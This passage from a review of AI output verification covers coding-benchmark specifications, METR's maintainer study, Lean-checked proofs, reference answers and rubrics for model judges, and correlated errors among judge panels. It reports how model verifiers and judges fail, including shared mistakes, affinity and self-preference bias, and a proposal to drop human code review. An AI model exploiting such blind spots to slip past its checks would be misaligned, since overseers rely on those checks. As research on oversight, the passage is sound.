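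This helped, but less than one might hope. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks, when both specifications in a pair were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time if they were written in the same language and 21.9% if they were written in different languages, a reduction of about an eighth. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder tasks, the rate fell by about two fifths, from 10.1% to 5.7%.

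Depending on the model and benchmark, 44% to 69% of the specifications that the method accepted were correct, compared with 26% to 63% for voting. A specification counted as correct only if it allowed every right output in the tests and rejected every faulty program. Many of the wrong ones were still useful. Accepted specifications that allowed all the right outputs rejected 98.6% of faulty programs on HumanEval+ and 96.2% on LiveCodeBench. But acceptance did not prove that a specification was right, since at least three in ten accepted specifications were wrong.

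The method also abstained often. It accepted a specification for 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, and an expert would have had to handle the rest. Voting accepted one for 73.3% and 48.8%, but the model's initial samples contained a correct specification for only 39.2% and 13.0% of tasks, so many of the extra specifications that voting accepted must have been wrong. Dai and colleagues used two fairly small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, and the strongest current models would probably do better.

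Better models won't help when a request has more than one reasonable reading. One HumanEval+ task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside a second word, but the task description doesn't cover the case where the second word is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one of the artificial languages required the answer "false" in that case, while all ten in the other required "true". Both answers are reasonable, and only the person who wants the program can choose between them. A disagreement like this is useful mainly for identifying the question the expert needs to answer.

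### Code that passes its tests

Tests usually cover what a program should do, but software maintainers care about other things too. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches. Most of these had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

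The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human-written patches, which shows that the human standard is inconsistent. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The tests rarely rejected valid work. METR had maintainers review AI patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found this error on only one.

Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In other cases the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed errors they are supposed to catch. An earlier, much smaller METR study used harder tasks and METR's own staff as reviewers. None of the few test-passing patches they reviewed was ready to merge.

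METR says the 2026 result doesn't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and much of the recent improvement had been in code quality.

Experts can write down some of these further requirements. AI Beat reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a benchmark called FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building its tasks, and each task has a rubric written by a maintainer of the relevant project. The rubrics make the maintainers' standards reusable, but they took a lot of expert time to write.

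### Whether people still need to read the code

Reviewers have good reason to want a way out. In a survey of 239 code reviewers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, argues that people should stop reviewing code line by line. Martin has adopted "I will not read a line of this code" as a working rule, and relies instead on:

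- automatic rules that block the known faults of AI-written code;
- several different models as reviewers, one of which sees only the change, another the whole project and a third only the specification;
- an automatic cycle of review and repair;
- requirements that Martin writes, and a final trial of the finished software from a user's point of view.

For a service that reports live football scores, Martin would check whether the scores match what is happening on the field, whether responses arrive within 200 milliseconds and whether any passwords appear in the logs. Part of Martin's argument is that human review was never as good as people remember. No number of review rounds guaranteed correct code, and in Martin's experience much of the review was about style preferences and egos. More rounds of review by a model are inexpensive, and the model can also fix the problems it finds.

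Martin doesn't say this is safe, and accepts that some bugs will get through. People also used review to learn the code and keep track of what their colleagues were building, so teams that drop it will need another way to do both.

The flat reversal rate at the company that He and colleagues studied gives this position some support, as do their more detailed figures. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reversals per developer had grown 1.4 times, while changes had grown 1.8 times. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. If AI-written code had suddenly become much worse, at least one of these measures should have shown it.

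But people at the company still reviewed about two thirds of changes, so the study can't show what would happen if they stopped, as Martin proposes. One of its figures is also evidence against his proposal. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than changes overall, though He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the additional fixes were for old defects or new ones. They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go in without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

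The best objection to Martin's approach is that trying out the software only reveals faults that show up in the trial. A wrong football score is easy to notice, but a flaw that lets one customer read another's messages is hard to notice unless someone thinks to test for it. METR's maintainers found real errors by reading code that had already passed its tests. Martin's approach seems reasonable where failures are visible and easy to undo, but risky where a single missed flaw could expose private data or destroy records. The other models might catch such a flaw, but that depends on how good they are as reviewers, which the executable checks don't measure.

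Some developers are already moving in Martin's direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Changes with no detectable AI involvement had a human reviewer about 80% of the time throughout the period. For people who run fleets of coding agents, the rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

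### The experts' part in machine-checked mathematics

Substitution for human experts has gone furthest in mathematics, because a Lean proof leaves almost nothing for a human to check step by step. In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes an example from July 2026, when a colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written answer to a 60-year-old question in algebraic geometry. Buzzard declined to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later and was 1,076 lines long.

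Buzzard first made sure that the code wouldn't delete any files, since Lean programs can do that. He then confirmed in less than five minutes that the statement used only concepts from mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, that it matched the intended theorem, and that the proof compiled. The mathlib check rules out tricks like Rute's redefined addition. Buzzard didn't have to follow the proof to do any of this, but he did have to know what the statement should be.

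Buzzard also describes an earlier case where reading the statement mattered more. In May 2026, a company translated another AI-found result into Lean, but Lean checked only that the result holds if a deep theorem of number theory is true. Proving that theorem takes more than 100 pages. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI completed a version without this assumption, using a model that wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean for it. The kernel accepts both versions, so a user has to read the statement to see which one assumes the theorem without proof.

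The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 involved more human work. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits (0 or 1) and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. A bit's *influence* is how much the value changes, on average, when that bit flips. The conjecture says that if such a polynomial has degree $d$ and its values vary by a reasonable amount, some bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of $d$, however many bits there are. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the Lean files include a statement of the original conjecture as well as the main theorem.

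The words "however many bits there are" are essential to the formulation. Without them, the bound could shrink as the number of bits grows, and the problem would be trivial. The statement would follow from a standard inequality, and the kernel would accept that proof too. Experts had settled the right formulation long before. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture and showed why it matters by proving that, if it is true, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need.

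Experts also worked on the proof after Lean had accepted it. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, read it, sent PSI comments and wrote a shorter exposition. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it. The Lean certificate would have been enough to establish correctness once someone had confirmed that the statement proved in Lean was the conjecture. The exposition is mainly for people who want to understand why the conjecture is true or use the method elsewhere.

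People can be certain that a proof is correct long before they understand it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) reported at the time, in *The Mathocalypse*, that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that mathematicians now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have written an explanation that others can follow.

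People can misunderstand the consequences of a theorem even when it is correct and its formal statement is right. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers that the "dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson explained that the theorem rules out only a kind of speedup that few experts had expected to exist. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers, because that algorithm depends on a repeating pattern that random inputs don't have.

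## Checking against an answer or a source written by people

For most professional work, nobody can write an executable check. But a person may have written down what is right, and the verifier can compare the output with that text. The text can be a *reference answer* (a correct answer that the verifier sees while it grades), a *rubric* (a list of criteria), or a source document that the output is supposed to follow.

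### How a reference answer turns judging into comparing

In one accounting question, Abigail leases some telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each of its two years. The task is to work out what goes into the accounts for 2023. To answer, you need to know that the rules allow a simplified treatment for low-value leases, which spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over 24 months. Nine of those months fall in 2023, so the expense for that year is $7,875. Abigail has paid only $3,000 of it, so the accounts also show $4,875 as owed.

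A verifier without a reference has to work all of this out, while one with a reference only has to check whether the response reaches $7,875 and $4,875 by compatible steps, which is more a reading task than an accounting task. *Reference-Guided Verdict*, an early study of the method (2024), found that models could accurately grade answers to questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

People also benefit from having an answer or source to check against. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of its authors graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, with the official answer and the relevant legal documents in front of them. They didn't need specialised legal expertise, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88). A model verifier matched the human verdicts on 88.3% of answers. It accepted 85% of the answers that people had marked correct and rejected 97% of those they had marked wrong, so keeping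 only the accepted answers would reduce the error rate from 28% to about 1.4%. The legal verifier did far better than most verifiers in the student-program study. When it was wrong, it was nearly always too strict, such as when it rejected an answer that was accurate but vague.

So it's mainly the reference that replaces the expert here. Once it exists, either a model or a careful layperson can do the grading.

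### The *No Free Labels* experiment

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a verifier's accuracy comes from the reference answer. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 business and finance questions, including the one about Abigail's telephones. Each question and its reference answer took about an hour to write, clean up and verify. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench benchmark.

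Six models answered all 200 questions, and the researchers collected three human labels for each of the 1,200 responses. The annotators graded strictly, so one wrong part made the whole response incorrect. After dropping the 14% of responses on which the labels gave no clear verdict, the researchers had five of the models grade the rest under three conditions: with no reference, with the verifier's own answer as the reference, and with a human-written one. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators, as Cohen's kappa:

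| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Human-written answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

On questions it couldn't answer, GPT-4o did little better than chance until it saw the human answer. The margins in the last column are wide, at about ±0.14, but the other four verifiers showed the same pattern. (The jump from 0.59 to 0.81 in the bottom row probably means little, since on F1, another accuracy measure, the two groups of questions came out about equal.)

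A good reference also mattered more than a good verifier. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached a kappa of 0.63 over all questions when given human-written references. GPT-4o reached 0.47 without a reference and 0.52 with its own answers as references. Zheng and colleagues' remedy of having the verifier solve each problem first is therefore limited, because it helps mainly when the verifier's solution is right.

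The study's design makes the human references look somewhat better than they are, because the annotators saw the same references as the verifier and had instructions to treat them as correct even when they found an error. The kappas therefore measure whether the verifier compares answers with the references as a person would. If a reference were wrong, the verifier and the annotators could agree perfectly and both be mistaken. This probably didn't happen often, since the analysts had checked one another's references repeatedly, but a company with less carefully checked references would get equally high agreement and learn much less from it.

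The models in this experiment date from 2024, but newer work supports the same conclusion. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested verifiers in three languages and found that they tended to credit wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and where the researchers had human labels, the reversals mostly brought the verifier closer to them. Current models would answer many of the finance questions correctly, so they would need references less often. They would still need them for the questions they get wrong, and without a reference nobody knows in advance which those are.

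### Wrong and outdated references

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that came with MT-Bench. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 for mathematics and reasoning and found 15 faulty. Some gave a wrong final answer, and others reached the right one by invalid reasoning. Anyone who ran the benchmark with its default settings was grading against these faulty answers.

To measure the effect of bad references, the researchers edited the human-written ones to keep their style but end in a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five verifiers was 0.69 with correct references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the subtly wrong ones. A reference taken from an unrelated question did no harm (0.50), presumably because it contained nothing to compare. The subtly wrong references mostly made verifiers reject correct responses, though occasionally a verifier detected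 the mistake and disregarded the reference.

Overruling a wrong reference is useful, but a mistaken verifier can also overrule a correct one. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and measured how often verifiers still graded by the reference they were given. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy by this standard fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. It often rejected responses that matched the replacement exactly. This is a practical worry when facts change, for example when a company has appointed a new chief executive since the model was trained. An up-to-date reference then looks wrong to the model, which may reject the correct answer.

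GPT-5 had largely overcome this problem, falling only from 97.6% to 95.3%. But a verifier that follows its reference this closely will also repeat the reference's mistakes, so it is more important that someone has checked the reference.

A reference also can only be used to check the parts of a response that it covers. The rules for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024) accept "December 20, in Paris" when the reference is "December 20", provided that the extra information isn't wrong. The prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *MSQA* (2026) doesn't include that condition, so extra information doesn't count against a response if the core answer is correct. A response could therefore give the right month, add made-up details about what happened then, and still pass. This rule is reasonable for scoring a quiz but bad for approving text that people will read and believe.

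### Questions with many acceptable answers

When several different answers would be acceptable, a reference can mislead the verifier. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for factual errors in summaries of news articles. People had already marked which sentences were wrong. The researchers varied whether the model saw the article, a correct summary written by a person, both or neither:

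| Shown along with the summary | Correct sentences flagged as wrong | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
| A correct human summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the human summary | 70% | 0.618 |

The human summary didn't help by itself, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues think this is because two good summaries of the same article can include different facts. If a sentence is true to the article but the reference summary leaves that fact out, the verifier finds no support for it and flags it. It is less clear why a verifier with both texts would rely on the summary. They suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one, but they didn't test this.

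They made this comparison with one model and one collection of summaries, so it may not hold everywhere. On questions with a single right answer, though, the same model did better with the reference answer (0.919) than with background text containing the answer (0.852), and far better than with neither (0.645). This difference between the two tasks fits their explanation.

Other open-ended tasks give mixed results. For language teaching, *L2-Bench* (2026) ranked a prompt that included a reference equal to or slightly above a plain prompt, but ranked a prompt that included a reference and also asked for step-by-step reasoning below the plain one. In law, *GPBam* (2026) has three models grade German exam essays against a reference solution, although adequate essays can differ a great deal in wording. As a sensible precaution, the models also grade the reference solution itself, the solution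 to a different case, and an "answer" that only repeats the facts. If either of the last two gets a good mark, the verifier is giving credit for something other than legal analysis.

### Rubrics

A rubric lists what any good answer must contain, so different answers can pass. For a request to plan a walking tour for elderly visitors, the criteria might be that the plan includes rest breaks and that the routes are accessible. The verifier marks each criterion yes or no, and a program adds up the points.

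Rubrics also help with inconsistency among human experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from the Thai bar exam that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it a 1 explained that the candidate had reached an acceptable conclusion but omitted the decisive section of the law. Three models identified the same omission and gave 5.5 or 6. A rubric can set in advance how many points to deduct for such an omission, though it can't show that the deduction is right. The same examiner also thought that the candidate hadn't explained the law's good-faith exception, while one of the models found that reasoning in the answer. A rubric can require the reasoning, but someone still has to judge whether the answer contains it.

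Having a model write the rubrics would save experts a lot of work, but it made verifiers less accurate in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). On 1,147 pairs of responses where people had said which was better, verifiers were about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. Since the verifiers were the same, the difference came from the criteria rather than the models' ability to apply them. More computation didn't close the gap, because it kept improving results with human-written rubrics but helped less and less with model-written ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, models are good at checking requirements that the request states, but often fail to list the ones it only implies, like the rest breaks.

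This gap is large partly because the researchers kept pairs that tend to fool a verifier, such as those in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. It would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, also found that model-written rubrics had so far fallen short of expert ones, but the models in those comparisons had to write them without seeing a reference solution.

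*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), however, reports that annotators ranked automatically compiled rubrics for long research reports above human-written ones. The system had extracted the important points from many reports and merged them. This can easily produce a more complete list than one person would think of, and coverage was one of the things the annotators had to rank. But such a rubric can't include a point that all the reports missed, and an expert might consider that point the most important.

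In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), financial experts write general guidance once, on matters such as which evidence counts and how to allocate points. For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol then writes a rubric, finding a source or running a calculation for every value that a correct answer should contain. Claude Opus 5 reopens each source and recomputes each value, a program enforces the experts' rules, and a person steps in when a rubric fails. On three benchmarks, scores from these rubrics tracked those from expert-written rubrics as closely as the best competing method did, and analysts preferred the new rubrics in a blind review. The analysts worked for the company that led the project, so an outside test would be useful. Still, this is probably the best evidence so far that models can write usable rubrics. The system succeeds partly because its models have expert guidance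 and a way to look up facts, which the models in *RubricBench* lacked.

Even a good expert rubric leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. A response can meet every criterion and still contain a dangerous suggestion that none of them mentions, which is a particular concern with rubrics doctors write for medical advice. Some qualities are also hard to put in a list. The legal review gives weighing, judgment and persuasiveness as examples of qualities that criteria fixed in advance may not capture.

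### Source documents

Much of what models write is supposed to be based on documents, such as the article being summarized or the papers a research report cites. The verifier then has to judge whether the source supports the claim.

Kumar and colleagues describe a case where a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost couldn't be determined from them. A verifier that was given only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs, because the reply was fluent and suitably cautious. When the verifier was also given the passages, it found the error, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

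A stronger model can't make up for a missing source. On 1,100 claims from 11 collections, three verifiers had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the source document. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive, cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, but scored far lower without the source than Gemini did with the source.

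These verifiers are useful, but most people would not trust them unsupervised. Gemini 2.5 Flash still flagged 15% of supported claims, and its balanced accuracy implies that it caught only about 70% to 74% of unsupported ones. The source helped little on summaries of long documents, where it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Selecting the relevant part first seems to help, since on another dataset the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the verifier's ability to find errors. Selecting the wrong text is worse than selecting too much. When the researchers substituted a source from a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, whereas mixing the right source with ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only a few points.

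Ordinary software, with no AI model, can check whether a cited paper exists, whether it contains a quotation word for word, and whether the journal has retracted it. The verifier then only has to judge whether the cited passage supports the claim.

Neither the software nor the verifier checks whether the source is right. If the passage on building costs is ten years old, an answer that repeats its figures will pass. So will an answer that accurately cites the one study that found an effect and ignores five that didn't, because its claims are supported and the other five studies aren't among the documents given to the verifier. An expert in the field would notice both problems, often without opening the source.

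### How far this replaces expertise

Written standards save a lot of expert time because people can reuse them. The finance questions took about 160 hours to prepare, which is ten minutes for each of the 960 responses that six models gave. With 60 models, it would be one minute per response. People can save more time by checking references instead of writing them. Krumdick and colleagues also tried references that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct, and average agreement was 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for human-written ones. This works only for questions that a model can answer, so experts still have to write the references for the hardest ones.

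The larger limitation is that a reference answer fits only the question it was written for. A company that already had a correct answer to a customer's question could send it and wouldn't need the generator. References are therefore most useful for exams, benchmarks and training, where many responses to the same question need grading. A company can use them to learn which generator is better, or how often one is wrong on similar questions, but not to check whether a particular answer to a new question is right.

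Rubrics and source documents can be used to check new outputs, but they cover only what their writers foresaw, and they become outdated. Lee, Yun and colleagues point out that in finance, each new company filing can change which figures are correct, and two institutions with different compliance rules may need different standards for the same question. Their system can look up the new figures by itself, but it can't determine that the guidance no longer fits, for instance because a new kind of investment carries a risk the guidance doesn't mention.

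A verifier gives little warning when this happens, because it compares the unforeseen case with the old standard and returns a verdict as usual. An expert can find such cases by reading a sample of the verdicts, ideally one that includes both accepted and rejected outputs. If the standard is too narrow, the verifier will reject good answers, and somebody may complain about them. But nobody has a reason to look at the bad answers it accepts when the standard omits a new kind of error.

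## Whether two models make the same mistakes

Without a test to run or a written answer to compare with, a verifier has to rely on its own knowledge, so it can catch the generator's errors only where that knowledge is right. If both models make the same mistake, their agreement looks like evidence that the answer is correct.

Suppose a generator and a verifier would each get 10% of a set of four-option questions wrong. The verifier solves each question itself and accepts the generator's answer if the two answers match, which is roughly what Zhou and colleagues found verifiers doing. If the models err independently, both are wrong on 1% of questions. With three wrong options to choose from, they pick the same one a third of the time, so the verifier accepts a wrong answer on 0.33% of questions.

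Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for errors that aren't independent. If the models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two of the studies below found an average error correlation of 0.39 among one group of models, and 60% agreement between models that were both wrong in another group. With those values, both models are wrong on 4.5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 2.7%, about eight times the independent figure. For 10,000 questions:

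| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 100 | 451 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 33 | 271 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 967 | 729 |
| Right answers accepted | 8,100 | 8,451 |
| Right answers rejected | 900 | 549 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Verdicts that match the ground truth | 90.7% | 91.8% |

The correlated verifier is still useful because it cuts the error rate from 10% to 3.1%, but anyone who assumes independence will expect 0.4%. The bottom row is also a problem for the fourth premise, that agreement with experts shows a verifier can replace them. The correlated verifier would agree with a perfect expert slightly more often than the independent one would, because the two models also tend to be right on the same questions.

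### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models, mostly using public records of multiple-choice tests. One set of records covered 71 models and 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and another covered 349 models and 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, the researchers took only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Including the other questions would have made any two accurate models look alike.

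On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

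Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because exam writers try to make wrong options tempting. Two people who had studied the same subject would also choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance. But the user still gets the wrong answer, whatever the reason the models agree.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. On Helm, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. A stronger verifier will therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes is likely to match those of a strong generator.

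Mistakes in the answer key probably aren't the main cause of this pattern. They could produce it, because accurate models would all give the right answer and all be marked wrong. But Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.28 on a collection of simple statements with almost no mistakes in the answer key, compared with 0.24 on their dataset with the most such mistakes.

The correlation seems to be even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. All sensible forecasters also miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Still, the paper seems right that asking all three models tells you only slightly more than asking one.

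### Verifiers that favour similar models

Shared errors also distort the scores a verifier gives. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, with its own answers as the key for grading other models. The judge therefore gave credit for answers that repeated its mistakes and marked correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge and lowered those of stronger ones. A judge that is right 80% of the time would give a perfect model a score of 80%. A company that uses a trusted older model to decide whether a new one is better may therefore miss much of the improvement.

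Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them, which they call *affinity bias*, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. This required a measure of resemblance that doesn't simply reward accuracy. Theirs, called CAPA, works on multiple-choice questions:

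1. For each question, take the probability that each model gives to each option, and work out how likely the two are to choose the same one. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, $c_{obs}$.
2. Work out how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. This is the expected agreement, $c_{exp}$.
3. Calculate how much of the possible agreement beyond $c_{exp}$ the models reach:

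$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies would predict. If we treat each chosen answer as certain, the correlated pair in the table above has an observed agreement of 87.2% and an expected agreement of 81.3%, so CAPA is about 0.32. Unlike some older measures, CAPA counts two *different* wrong answers as a disagreement, which matters here because a verifier that compares answers would catch that error.

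Nine judges then graded 39 models on 8,707 hard questions. Each model answered every question twice, once with answer options and once without. The answers with options gave the model's true accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. The judges marked the answers without options as right or wrong, with no reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41% on the version with options).

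Across all models, a judge's scores rose with CAPA, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The remaining correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge, and generally lower for larger judges. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability, which nobody knows how to do well. But Kim and colleagues' exercise shows that shared errors alone can produce this kind of bias, even if the judge doesn't favor a familiar style.

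Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this. If the trend continues, errors will become harder for people to find while model verifiers become less likely to catch them.

The extreme case of affinity bias is *self-preference*, where a judge overrates its own output. The evidence for it is mixed. A strong model may rate its answers highly because they are good, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the bias as the gap between the judge's score and a separate, trusted one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined four well-known studies and found that judges' uncertainty about hard cases accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels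 Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when judges didn't know who had produced the work. But labelling work as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

Other recent results suggest that models do have a real bias towards their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even when judges graded by written criteria, and it was stronger when a judge recognised its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each of eight judges ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer is an easy precaution, but it doesn't prevent shared errors, which don't depend on a judge recognising its own output.

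### How many votes a panel is worth

A common remedy is to ask several models and take the majority verdict. The argument for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which applies to questions with two possible answers. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the jury grows, approaching 100%. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 89.6% of the time, and among nine, 98.0%.

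When errors are correlated, each extra vote adds less. Averaging $k$ independent votes divides their variance by $k$. If every pair of votes has correlation $r$, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of $1+(k-1)r$. The panel is then only as informative as a smaller panel of independent voters, with size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the Kish formula, after the statistician Leslie Kish, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the *effective number of votes*. It can never exceed $1/r$, no matter how many judges someone adds:

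| Judges | Votes at r = 0.1 | Votes at r = 0.391 | Votes at r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.95 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 2.18 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 2.52 | 1.29 |

The middle column uses the correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli treated their majority answer as the truth. Two further datasets came from the same human-labelling project, and a fourth, RewardBench, asks which of two responses is better. The table also gives Kohli's estimate of how accurate the panel would be if judges with the same error rates voted independently:

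| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Better response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The best judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, but identifying that judge requires labelled examples. A panel protects against choosing a bad one. On the first dataset, the panel scored 72.0%, compared with an average of about 67.5% for the individual judges and 64.4% for the worst. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one, excluding one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on others.

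The figures for unanimous verdicts are probably the most important for anyone who relies on a panel. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli estimates that a unanimous verdict would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time if the judges' errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of these they gave the same wrong answer. If each judge had chosen at random between the two wrong answers, all nine would have agreed only once in 256 times.

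Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which the human annotators had disagreed, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. This doesn't explain the whole effect, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

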